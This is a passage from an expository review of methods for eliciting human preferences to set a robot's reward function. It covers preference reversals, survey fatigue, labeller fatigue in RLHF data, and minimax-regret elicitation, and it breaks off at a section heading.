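3. Show interests, preferences and outcomes side by side, and update them at once when the user changes something.
4. Start from a profile with default preferences that the user can adjust.

People can find a task easy and enjoyable and still give answers that send the robot down the wrong route, so effort and liking don't measure accuracy. The third study couldn't have measured accuracy, because participants entered the preferences of a fictional 35-year-old father rather than their own.

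In the first study, the researchers turned the ratings into ranked lists of nine holidays, and participants judged how well each list matched their own ordering. On the ordinary scale, lists from single features and lists from whole holidays scored about equally well, averaging 6.0 and 6.2. The AffectButton produced worse lists (p = 0.019), although people liked using it. Pommeranz and colleagues blame their formula, which added up the three numbers for each expression and so gave an angry face the same score as a surprised one.

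The researchers also used a simple rule to rank all 27 holidays from people's judgements of single features. These rankings were far closer than random lists to the ones people had made by sorting cards. But the researchers admit that the card rankings are a doubtful standard, because people found sorting the cards the most tedious task.

### Whether people accept pairwise questions

Users' reactions to a questionnaire matter even if they don't measure its accuracy, because people who dislike it may refuse to use it. *User acceptance of multi-criteria decision support systems* (Aloysius, Davis and colleagues, 2006) compared two ways of collecting weights, keeping the task and the rest of the software the same. Users rated the importance of each feature on its own in one version and compared features in pairs in the other.

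The 153 participants were less keen to use the pairwise version and judged it less accurate. Aloysius and colleagues conclude that designers have to weigh any theoretical advantage of a method against the risk that users will reject it. As Pommeranz and colleagues note, the participants' opinion about accuracy doesn't mean that the pairwise version led to worse decisions. Pairwise questions may feel worse because they make people face a conflict that separate ratings let them avoid. Someone can rate both salary and holidays 9 out of 10, but that doesn't help software decide between a job with more of one and a job with more of the other.

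A newer survey, reported in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025), had a different result. It asked people in Germany to imagine having a severe progressive disease and having to choose among treatments that differed in effectiveness, side effects and how patients took them. Participants tried five methods of expressing their preferences and rated each on six statements, such as whether it had let them express which treatment they preferred.

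Participants clearly preferred PAPRIKA, rating it best on five of the six statements. This method shows pairs of treatments that differ in two features. For example, one treatment might be more effective but require a monthly infusion, while the other is less effective but comes as a daily pill. The standard gamble and the time trade-off had the next-best ratings. The two lowest-rated methods on every statement except the one about complexity were dividing 100 points among the features and picking the most and least important feature from a set.

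PAPRIKA forces people to make trade-offs, since each treatment is better in one way and worse in another, so a dislike of trade-offs can't explain both results. The participants in Munich compared treatments with definite characteristics, whereas the users in the earlier experiment compared features in the abstract. The Munich participants could also say that two treatments were equally good. Either difference may have made the questions more acceptable. The respondents were also unusual. Of the 258 people who started the survey, 123 finished, and 60% of those had a university degree. Fusiak and colleagues left out everyone who gave up, which may have removed the people who found the methods hardest.

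### Two road-safety programmes

Researchers have to ask the same question in two formats to find out whether the format changes the answers as well as the experience of giving them. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) give the classic example in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 article. They told participants that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and that the transport ministry was considering two programmes to reduce that number.

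| Programme | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

One group of participants chose between the programmes, and 67% picked X. Other participants saw the same table with one of the two costs missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Psychologists call this matching, and it is a stated-value question, like asking how many minutes of delay are as bad as a spill.

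An answer to the matching question implies a choice between the two programmes. Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, so the two are equally good for someone who would pay at most about $614,000 to prevent a death. The table shows what different answers imply when the cost of X is missing.

| Cost that makes X as good as Y | Implied value of preventing a death | Implied choice when X costs $55 million |
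|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $257,000 | Y |
| $55 million | $614,000 | Either |
| $80 million | $971,000 | X |

Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X. A ministry that asked people to choose between the programmes would conclude that the public wants the one that saves more lives. If it asked them for a number instead, it would conclude that almost everyone wants the cheaper one. Neither question includes a percentage, so the difference can't arise because people misweight stated probabilities.

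Different people answered the two questions, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. If the groups held similar views and the format made no difference, the two percentages should be close. A gap of 63 points means that at least 63% of people would give contradictory answers if they faced both questions and responded as these groups did.

### Prominence and scale compatibility

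Tversky and colleagues attribute the gap to the prominence effect. The feature people consider more important gets more weight when they choose than when they match. Someone choosing between the programmes can decide without any arithmetic by finding a good reason, such as "lives matter more than money", but someone filling in a cost has to think about how much money and how many lives.

In its extreme form, choosing by the more important feature means ignoring amounts altogether. Pommeranz and colleagues built their full holiday rankings with a rule that compares two holidays on the most important feature and moves to the next only if they tie. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic rule, because dictionaries order words the same way. A person who applied it to the road-safety problem would choose X whether it cost $55 million or $5 billion.

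The effect also appears in problems that don't involve lives or money. In another problem, participants had to hire a production engineer and were told that technical knowledge mattered more than human relations. One candidate scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. About two thirds chose the candidate with better technical knowledge, but only about a third of the matching answers favoured that candidate.

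In 1975, Slovic found a similar pattern within individuals. His participants first adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equally good, and later chose between them. They mostly chose the option that was better on the more important feature, though they should have shown no consistent preference if their matching answers reflected what they wanted. As further support, Pommeranz and colleagues cite three studies by Fischer and colleagues, in which people gave the most important feature more weight when their goal was to choose than when it was to find a matching value.

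Another explanation, scale compatibility, is that people give extra weight to information in the same unit as their answer, such as money or points. A person who fills in the cost of a road-safety programme is thinking in dollars, so they may give cost more weight than they do when choosing between programmes.

The road-safety problem can't show which explanation is right. Cost is both the less important feature and the unit of the answer, so prominence and scale compatibility both predict that matching will favour the cheaper programme. A third explanation is that people may start from the cost they see and adjust it too little. They might fill in $30 million for X when they see $12 million for Y, or $40 million for Y when they see $55 million for X. Both answers make the difference in cost too small and imply a preference for Y. To separate these explanations, researchers can ask people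 to fill in the number of deaths instead. Scale compatibility would then increase the weight on deaths, while prominence would still make that weight lower than in a choice.

### Preference reversals

Bets provide stronger evidence for scale compatibility. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
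- Risky bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but asked for a higher price to sell the risky one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found it among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott suspected that weak incentives or careless methods were responsible, but in 1979 they found the same reversals in experiments designed to rule out both explanations.

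These answers can cost a person money. Suppose she prefers the safe bet but values it at $3.50 and the risky one at $5. If she acts on all three answers, she'll buy the risky bet for $5, swap it for the safe one and sell that for $3.50. She ends up with no bet and $1.50 less than she started with.

Scale compatibility explains why people price the risky bet so high. A price is an amount of money, so people focus more on the $16 prize when they set a price than when they choose between the bets. Probability weighting alone can't explain the reversal, because a person who misjudged the chances in the same way in both tasks would still rank the bets consistently.

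Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated the cause more directly in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a sure amount of money. In about two thirds of the reversals, people preferred the sure amount to the risky bet, even though they had priced the bet higher. Only about a tenth involved choices that contradicted one another. Reversals also occurred with payments that were certain but delayed. People often chose a smaller, earlier payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one.

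If scale compatibility also affects the robot's user, the unit the user answers in will change the stated c. Asking how many minutes are as bad as one spill would give extra weight to minutes, so each minute would seem worse and the stated c would be too low. Asking how many spills are as bad as two hours of delay would give extra weight to spills and make the stated c too high. A designer could ask both questions and compare the answers. A gap between them would be a warning, but a small gap wouldn't prove that either answer was right.

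### Which answer to trust

The disagreement between numbers and choices in these experiments shows that at least one of the two formats is distorted, but not that the choices are right. Suppose the manager gives spills one and a half times their proper weight when she chooses a route, because avoiding a spill is the more important goal, and gives minutes one and a quarter times their proper weight when she states c in minutes. The figures are invented, but the directions follow from prominence and scale compatibility. The robot's two routes still tie at c = 30.

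| True c | Best route | Route she chooses | c she states | Route implied by her number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B (she acts as if c were 37.5) | 20 | A |
| 35 | B | B (she acts as if c were 52.5) | 28 | A |

The stated value leads to the right route in the first row, and the choice does in the second, but both formats are distorted in both rows. The designer can't tell the two managers apart, because all the designer sees from either one is a choice of B and a stated value below 30.

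There are still reasons to trust choices more. Choosing is closer to what the robot has to do, and it avoids the distortion that answering in a particular unit can cause. In the 1990 study of bets, people's choices also mostly agreed with one another, while their prices didn't fit the pattern. The researchers therefore said that people had overpriced the risky bet. But this treats choices as the standard, and someone who trusted prices could say that people had undervalued the bet when choosing. The consistency of the choices doesn't show that they were right, because people can make the same mistake repeatedly.

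The choices in the road-safety problem also fit the values that government agencies use. Agencies in rich countries commonly value preventing a death at well over $614,000, which would make X the better programme. But they derive these values largely from surveys and from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work, so the values themselves depend on what people say and choose.

The best argument for matching is that it makes people consider amounts. A designer needs to know how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a spill, and a person who always picks the spill-free route because "spills are worse" hasn't given that information. Ignoring amounts can also defeat a person's own aims. Programme Y prevents 30 deaths for $12 million, while X prevents 100 for $55 million. If the ministry could run four programmes like Y in different regions, with the same effect in each, it would prevent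 120 deaths for $48 million. Anyone who chose X because lives matter more than money should prefer the four programmes, but they can only see this by comparing costs per life.

Choices also change with the wording of the options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, only 22% preferred the certain option. Asking for choices instead of numbers avoids the problem of units, but a designer still has to decide whether to describe a route by its spills or by its clean deliveries.

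Many psychologists go further and conclude that people often have no settled preference for a question to reveal. Instead, people form one while answering, and the question influences the result. Tversky considered the effect of elicitation methods perhaps the most important evidence that preferences are constructed in this way. Pommeranz and colleagues cite several accounts of how people construct them. According to Weber and Johnson, people judge an option by what they can remember about it, and their mood affects what comes to mind first. Simon and colleagues found that as people worked towards a decision, their liking grew for the features of the option they would choose and fell for those of the option they would reject.

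That finding is a problem for anyone who checks answers by asking again. If choosing route B makes the manager dislike spills more, her later answers will agree with her first choice partly because she made it. Default profiles like those Pommeranz and colleagues recommend save effort, but they could have a similar effect, because a user with no firm view may adopt whatever preferences the profile contains.

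How far this applies probably depends on how familiar people are with the subject. Most people know whether they like camping. Pommeranz and colleagues chose holidays for their first study because they expected people to have such preferences or form them easily. Few people have considered what they would pay to prevent a traffic death. An office manager who has cleaned up many spills may have a more stable c than someone who has never seen the robot.

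Even if there is no single true c, a designer can ask whether the uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose the manager says 25 when asked for a number, but her choices between routes imply 45. The designer can ignore the disagreement unless the two routes are equally good at some value of c between these. If that value is 30, the designer could show her that her number implies route A and her choices imply route B, and ask which she wants to keep. The conversation may shape her decision, but she will make it knowing how many minutes she is giving up to avoid each spill.

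## Long questionnaires: what happens to later answers

Switching from stated numbers to yes-or-no questions makes a questionnaire longer, which could cost accuracy if people answer less carefully as it goes on.

### How many answers a given precision takes

Hui and Boutilier's toolbar study has 18 outcomes, and a designer needs to find the utilities of 16 of them. If each yes-or-no answer halves the range of possible utilities for an outcome, narrowing that range to 0.1 or less takes up to four answers per outcome, or up to 64 in total if the designer treats every outcome separately.

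Narrowing the range to 0.01 takes only three more answers per outcome. Adding a feature lengthens the questionnaire more, because a feature with three levels, such as three icon sizes, triples the number of outcomes.

| Model | Unknown values | Questions for a range of 0.1 | Questions for a range of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three toolbar features, each outcome separate | 16 | 64 | 112 |
| One more three-level feature, each outcome separate | 52 | 208 | 364 |
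| Three toolbar features, values added up | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| One more three-level feature, values added up | 6 | 24 | 42 |

The last two rows assume that an outcome's utility is the sum of a separate value for each feature. This cuts the number of questions by at least three quarters, but the assumption fails for people like the holidaymakers whose best and worst trips had a feature in common. The imprecision of the separate values also adds up, so some outcomes will have wider ranges than the target. Methods that choose each question based on earlier answers can reduce the number of questions further.

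These counts assume that people never make mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four answers about an outcome are right is 66%, and the designer can expect to put five or six of the 16 utilities in the wrong range. If tiredness raises the error rate to 20%, that number rises to about nine. The designer could ask each question several times and use the majority answer, but that would make the questionnaire even longer.

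### Stated length and question order in web surveys

The participants in the toolbar study who did real tasks for every question got tired early, but Hui and Boutilier didn't measure how this affected the answers. Survey researchers Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) looked at this more directly in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*. They told people that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they randomized the order of the question blocks so that a difference between early and late answers couldn't come from the questions themselves.

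Galesic and Bosnjak found that 75% of people who were told to expect a 10-minute questionnaire started it, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. The longer the stated length, the fewer people finished. People also answered later questions faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and gave more similar ratings to items in a grid. Practice could explain the faster answers, but it doesn't explain the shorter replies or more similar ratings.

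*Dropouts on the Web* (Galesic, 2006) used a nearly identical design and looked closely at the people who dropped out. The two papers are too similar to count as independent evidence. The respondents were 958 unemployed people in Croatia, and the questionnaire had about 180 questions in 20 blocks. People in the two shorter groups could stop after the fifth or twelfth block, or continue.

| Stated length | Average time for those who finished | Quit before the end of their version |
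|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 32% |
| 20 minutes | 26.8 minutes | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 38.4 minutes | 53% |

Most people who quit did so early. About 30% of all respondents had left after roughly ten minutes, and the dropout rate then slowed. Those who quit gave worse answers just before they left. In the last block they completed, they answered 89% of the questions, compared with 94% in their earlier blocks, and their open answers were about half as long.

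The people who stayed reported little strain. After each block, respondents rated how burdensome it had been on a seven-point scale. Galesic estimates that this rating rose by less than a fifth of a point over 20 blocks, while interest rose slightly more. These averages are too favorable because the people who found the questions most burdensome were more likely to have left.

Losing the people who quit barely changed the survey's results. After Galesic adjusted for differences such as age and education, those who quit and those who stayed differed on about as many of the 173 closed questions as chance would produce. This is reassuring for a pollster, who wants an average, but it doesn't help someone designing a robot for one office. If the manager quits halfway, the designer can't learn her value for c from other people's answers.

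Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, found less harm from length. They randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to a questionnaire of 182 questions, described as taking 35 minutes, or one of 274 questions, described as taking 50. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Of the 121 questions put to everyone in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the shorter version and 3.4 in the longer one. Both versions ended with a section that included 21 questions about personal values, and people varied their answers to these just as much in the longer version as in the shorter one.

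The Austrian result doesn't contradict the Croatian one. If people's answers deteriorate after 20 minutes, they would have done so in both Austrian versions, so the comparison only shows that the additional questions did no measurable harm. The Austrian respondents also received €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 afterwards, while Galesic's respondents had at most the chance of a prize. Splitting a long questionnaire may not help either. Hanson and colleagues report that Peytchev and colleagues got a lower response rate when they split a 30-minute survey into two 15-minute parts than when they kept it whole.

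### How careless answers distort a weight

Satisficing is survey researchers' term for settling for a good-enough answer instead of working out the best one. Straight-lining is an extreme form, in which a person keeps giving the same response whatever the question. The effect on a reward function depends on the format and order of the questions.

When the manager rated the routes, she took off three points for three extra minutes and four for the 10% spill risk, which gave c = 40. Now suppose she rates the spill risk late in a long questionnaire, when her ratings have become more uniform, and takes off only two points for it. The designer concludes that 0.1c = 2 and c = 20, and the robot takes the wrong route. The estimate is biased because she rated the extra time while she was fresh and the spill risk when she was tired. If both deductions had shrunk by half, their ratio would have stayed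 the same and c would still be 40.

Someone who says yes to every bound query ends up with a c close to the top of the range. When choosing between two routes, a person might always pick the one on the left. This only adds noise if the software places the routes at random, but if the safe route is always on the left, it looks like an extreme fear of spills.

A tired person may also resort to choosing by a single feature. If the manager always picks the route with the lower spill risk, her choices are perfectly consistent, and the designer infers a very large c.

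Drop-out leaves missing answers rather than false ones. If the manager quits before the questions about spills, the designer has to use a default value or another person's answers. Randomizing the question order spreads the gaps across features when many people take part, but it can't recover the weight for a feature that a particular person was never asked about.

### Telling noise from a changed preference

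Economists who study transport and the environment often use stated-choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between described options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. These choices resemble answers to a designer's comparison queries, so researchers can use them to check whether later answers become noisier or reflect different weights.

The method adds one number, called the scale, to the logistic formula for the robot's routes:

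P(person chooses B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(R(B) − R(A)))

A higher scale α means a person's choices follow the rewards more closely. The variance of the error is proportional to 1/α², so halving α quadruples it.

Suppose the risky route has a 10% spill risk and the safe one takes some extra minutes. The table shows how often a manager would choose the safe route when she is fresh, when her choices have become noisier, and when her c has changed.

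| Extra minutes on the safe route | c = 40, α = 1 | c = 40, α = 0.5 | c = 30, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 6 | 12% | 27% | 5% |

With two extra minutes, noise and a lower c have the same effect, so a designer who asks only about that pair can't tell them apart. The other rows let the designer distinguish them, because noise pulls every percentage towards 50 but leaves the tie at four minutes, while a change in c moves the tie. If the designer mistakes noise for a weaker preference, the estimate of c will be wrong even though the manager's preference hasn't changed.

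### Choice surveys with up to 16 questions

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, applied this method to five travel surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States. People made 8 to 16 choices each, in random order. The researchers estimated a separate scale for each position in the questionnaire, setting the first to 1.

They found no general decline. In one Atlanta sample of 1,110 people, the scale rose to 1.23 by the eighth and last choice, which suggests learning. Among Sydney commuters, the scale was 1.34 at the sixteenth choice, though that increase could be due to chance. Allowing for changes in noise made little difference to the estimated trade-offs. In the Atlanta sample, the estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from $8.12 to $8.09.

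The main exception was Danes who weren't commuting, whose scale fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first and second choices. Hess and colleagues traced this to the first question, where so many people picked the option on the left that their choices were easy to predict. Travel time had no significant effect on that first choice, and it was the least informative answer in this survey. A high scale can therefore reflect habit rather than careful thought.

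The researchers also fitted a separate set of weights to each position. If only the noise had changed, this should have improved the fit little. The separate weights fitted significantly better for two of the three Atlanta samples, both Danish samples and the British rail passengers, who became more sensitive to cost, time and safety by different amounts as they went on. Hess and colleagues also report a significantly better fit for the three Australian samples, but in those tests they counted fewer than half of the extra parameters that 16 separate models need. With the full count from their own formula, none of the three improvements over a change in noise alone is significant at the 5% level.

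When the weights changed, they mostly fluctuated without a clear direction. Hess and colleagues think the trends they found may show people discovering their true preferences, an idea they take from the economist Charles Plott. But they acknowledge that people who concentrate on fewer features over time could be either learning or getting tired. If people construct their preferences while answering, there may be no true weight to discover, and the designer still has to decide whether to believe the early answers or the late ones.

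Other choice surveys give mixed results, according to the review by Hess and colleagues. Caussade and colleagues found that choices became less noisy over the first nine questions and noisier after that, and Hu found the same pattern with the turning point after six. Bateman and colleagues found that the last of 16 questions was the most reliable. Bech and colleagues gave people 5, 9, 13 or 17 questions, and found that noise was slightly higher with 17 than with 5, but lower with 9 than with 5. Savage and Waldman found that answer quality fell online but not by post, which matters to designers who plan to use a screen.

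Economists worried about fatigue have most often cited a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly, who found a significant drop in scale over an average of 13 choices. Hess and colleagues suspect that the survey's design was partly responsible. Each person had nine options, and the software paired them at random until it had enough answers to infer the person's full ranking, so the same options may have come up repeatedly. That design is closer to reward elicitation than the surveys without fatigue are, because a designer who uses standard gambles repeats the same best and worst outcomes in every question and keeps asking until the answers are precise enough.

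### People who label the behaviour of AI systems

Preference labelling involves far more choices. At three to five seconds each, Christiano and colleagues' 700 comparisons for one robot task take 35 to 58 minutes of continuous work, and their 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game take four and a half to eight hours. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue in this kind of work. They also noted that researchers often test their methods on simulated answers, which aren't affected by fatigue.

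More recent measurements come mostly from people who label text. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, a 2025 paper on comparing chatbot answers side by side, reports that the quality of labels fell by 0.08 per hour when people made a plain choice between two answers, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 when they used a new method that the paper proposes. The faster decline with plain choices counts against the argument that they protect people from fatigue. But each method had only five annotators, so one or two careless people could have produced the difference.

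*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracks three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, which rose to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of them, runs of five or more also became more common in the same batches in which agreement between annotators fell most steeply. Longer runs can also occur without carelessness, when one label fits more of the texts. In random order, three equally common labels give an average run of 1.5, but if one label fits 60% of the texts and the others 20% each, the average is about 1.8. The fall in agreement at the same time makes fatigue more plausible, but three people are too few to say how common it is.

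Labels can also drift from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether certain phrases in research papers were annoying. They didn't know that 80 items appeared twice. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of these items, and the other did so for 67. One of them called 5.6% of phrases from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so the length of the session doesn't explain the jump.

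*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, to compare the scores the same person gave to answers to similar prompts. For the median person, the scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these pairs. Some of the differences may be justified, since the prompts were only similar. The comparison also doesn't separate early ratings from late ones, so the inconsistency on its own isn't evidence of fatigue.

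*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes when errors won't cancel out across many people labelling the same behaviour. If one tired person leans towards the safe route and another towards the fast one, the average can still be right. But if long shifts push most people the same way, more labels only make the designer more confident in the wrong answer. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, without measurements, and notes that preference datasets usually lack records of breaks and time on task, which makes the hypothesis hard for others to test.

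Researchers usually guard against fatigue by randomizing the order of questions and allowing breaks. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, describes giving people 200 comparisons in random order and letting them take breaks. Random order keeps the answers people give when tired from falling mainly on the same items, though it doesn't prevent fatigue. A learning system that chooses each question based on earlier answers can't fully randomize the order, so its last questions always come when the person is most tired.

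### How many questions a designer can ask

The travel surveys suggest that people can make about 16 choices without their answers becoming noisier overall. At seven questions per weight, that is enough to find two weights to within a minute on a scale from 0 to 100 minutes. It is also enough to find the four unknown values in the toolbar model that adds up its features, but not to value each of the 16 toolbar outcomes separately.

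There is little evidence about choice surveys of 64 questions or more. Hess and colleagues mention one by Brazell and Louviere with 96 choices, in which the scale rose up to a point and then fell. The Austrian respondents answered many more questions than that, but these were ordinary survey questions, most of which don't require weighing one feature against another. People may also keep answering carefully for longer when they will live with the result, as the office manager will. None of these experiments tested that, and none compared people's late answers with a known true weight, so they can't show at which question fatigue starts to send a robot down the wrong route.

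Asking broad questions before fine ones somewhat limits the harm from mistakes in later answers. Suppose the manager's c is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, but she says it is above 50 on the first of seven questions. Even if her other six answers are as accurate as they can be, the estimate ends up just above 50. A mistake on only the seventh question would change the estimate by less than a minute. A designer with several weights to find should therefore ask the broad questions about all of them before the fine ones. Based on the Danish survey, it may also help to start with a practice question whose answer doesn't count.

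The designer can repeat a few early questions at the end to see whether the answers have changed, but finding out why is harder. Hess and colleagues separated noise from changed weights by pooling the choices of hundreds of people. One manager answering 16 questions provides too little data for that. If she picks route B at the start and route A at the end, the designer can't tell from those two choices whether she got tired or changed her mind.

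## Yes-or-no questions that narrow a reward function

If a designer can count on only 16 or so careful answers, none of them should go on details that wouldn't change what the robot does. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier start from this idea in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their system keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the person's answers so far, and it doesn't try to shrink that set to a single one. It repeats three steps:

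1. Find the policy that loses least if the true reward function turns out to be the most unfavourable one in the set.
2. Stop if that loss is small enough.
3. Otherwise, ask about a reward value that could be causing the loss, and drop the reward functions that the answer rules out.

Each question is a bound query, which asks whether one reward value is at least a given number. The system sets this number halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible. The user or an expert can roughly guess the first limits. Regan and Boutilier consider answering yes or no less demanding than stating a number, but they didn't test this on people.

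### Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Let V(π, r) be the expected total reward of policy π if r is the true reward function, and let S be the set of reward functions that are still possible. Three definitions build on one another:

- Regret: R(π, r) = max V(π′, r) − V(π, r), where the maximum is over all policies π′
- Maximum regret: MR(π) = max R(π, r), where the maximum is over all r in S
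- Minimax regret: MMR = min MR(π), where the minimum is over all policies π

Regret is the reward the agent misses by following π instead of the best policy for r. Maximum regret is the most it could miss, given what the designer knows. The system picks the policy with the lowest maximum regret. If the true reward function is in S, no other policy can earn more than this policy by an amount greater than its maximum regret.

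Suppose the office manager has said only that a spill is as bad as 10 to 60 minutes of delay. Each route has its own worst case:

| Route | Worst c for this route | Its reward there | Reward of the other route | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 minutes, 10% spill risk) | 60 | −11 | −8 | 3 |
| B (8 minutes, no spills) | 10 | −8 | −6 | 2 |

The robot takes route B, because it can lose the manager at most two minutes per delivery. If she says c is above 30, the maximum regret of route B falls to 0 and the system stops. c could still be 31 or 59, but the robot would take route B either way.

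Most earlier work on agents with uncertain rewards used a more cautious rule, maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. If c lies between 10 and 40, route A could score as low as −9, so maximin picks route B with its certain −8. Minimax regret picks route A because it can be at most one minute worse than B, while B can be two minutes worse than A. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009), a set of conference slides, gives a starker example. One option is worth 2 under each of three possible utility functions, and another is worth 7, 7 and 1. Maximin picks the first option, although it could be five points worse than the second and at most one point better.

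Minimax regret has its own peculiarities, and Leonard Savage, the statistician who originally suggested the rule, didn't endorse it. For example, adding an option the robot will never take can change its choice between two others. Suppose the building also has a reckless route that takes two minutes and has a 25% chance of a spill. If c were 10, this route would score −4.5, so route B's maximum regret rises from 2 to 3.5. Route A's maximum regret stays at 3, and the reckless route's is 9. The robot now takes route A instead of B, although the manager's preferences haven't changed.

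The robot's choice also depends on the starting limits on c. With only routes A and B, lowering the upper limit from 60 to 45 cuts route A's maximum regret to 1.5, so the robot chooses A before the manager answers any questions. Someone also has to state those limits. If a novice sets them and underestimates how much she minds spills, the true c may lie outside them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

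### Choosing the most useful next question

A real reward function has many unknown values, and the system has to decide which to ask about. Regan and Boutilier base the decision on how often a policy visits each state. The visit frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. In their simulations the discount rate is 0.95, so a visit 14 steps into the future counts about half as much as an immediate one. The total reward of a policy is then a sum over all states and actions:

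V(π, r) = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

Without discounting, the frequencies for route A are five minutes of delay and 0.1 spills per delivery, which gives a total of −5 − 0.1c. A reward value that a policy never receives has a frequency of zero, so its size can't affect that policy's total.

The method scores each unknown value by multiplying the width of its range by its visit frequency. It compares the frequencies under two policies, the one with the lowest maximum regret and the rival that would beat it by the most in the worst case, and uses the higher one. For the robot, these policies are routes B and A. Only route A involves spills, so the score for c is 50 × 0.1 = 5.

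Suppose the designer also doesn't know how bad it is to block the freight lift, and the value could be anywhere from 0 to 500 minutes. If neither route uses the lift, the lift's score is 500 × 0 = 0. Always asking about the widest range first would be a simpler rule, but it would waste the manager's time on a question about the lift.

The score can still favor questions that don't affect the decision. If both routes start in the same noisy kitchen, the noise has a high visit frequency, but it lowers both totals equally and can't change which route is better. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, avoid this problem for one-step decisions. Their score depends on how differently an unknown value affects the two options, so anything the options share cancels out.

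After choosing which value to ask about, the system must choose a number to compare it with. The table shows, for several numbers, the minimax regret that would remain after asking the manager whether c is above that number, given an initial range of 10 to 60 for c.

| Question | Regret left after "yes" | Regret left after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is c above 20? | 1 | 0 |
| Is c above 30? | 0 | 0 |
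| Is c above 35? | 0 | 0.5 |
| Is c above 50? | 0 | 2 |

The halfway rule picks 35. If the manager's true c is 32, she has to answer four such questions (about 35, 22.5, 28.75 and 31.875) before route B's regret reaches zero, while one question about 30 would have been enough. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, study procedures that choose standard-gamble questions by how much they lower minimax regret, as in the table. This takes more computation per question, but the person may have fewer questions to answer.

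The best question in the table is equivalent to asking whether the robot should take route A or B. Boutilier's slides describe a version of the method that uses comparison queries, asking whether the person prefers the system's current choice to the rival that would cause the most regret. Viappiani and Boutilier show that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the person to choose from. A designer can therefore often ask about things the agent might really do, although in this example the manager then has to weigh the 10% spill risk herself.

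### How few questions a simulated user needs

Regan and Boutilier first tested the method on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and five actions, which gave 50 unknown reward values. On average, the method needed fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per value, to bring the regret to zero. It usually found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove that no reward function still in the set would make another policy much better.

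The method achieved this while leaving most of the reward function uncertain. At the end, 67.8% of the initial uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of all the ranges. Always asking about the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. Across all 20 problems, the method used no questions on most of the 1,000 reward values and up to eight on a few important ones.

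The second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers with varying workloads. It had 90 states and ten actions, so there were 900 reward values. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The method asked about only 12% of the values, compared with 68% under the maximin rule. The researchers had also assumed that a server never gets less useful with more resources or more demand, which restricted the possible rewards before any questions were asked.

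The exact calculation was too slow for this larger problem, so the researchers used a shortcut that can underestimate the regret but not overestimate it. The estimate is therefore not a strict guarantee, though the shortcut's average error was well under 10% in separate tests on random problems. The actual loss, which the researchers could compute because they knew the true rewards, also fell almost to zero.

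These results support the claim that an agent can do well without a precise reward function, but they are weak evidence that a person could supply the answers. A program generated every answer from the true reward function, so none was wrong, and the experiments didn't test the effects of fatigue or misunderstood questions. In the server problem, the method is meant to question computers, not people. A person who can give 16 careful answers at a time would need seven sittings to answer 100 questions. The server problem had only 50 unknown values, although a reward function built from a few features would need far fewer questions.

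### What one wrong answer does

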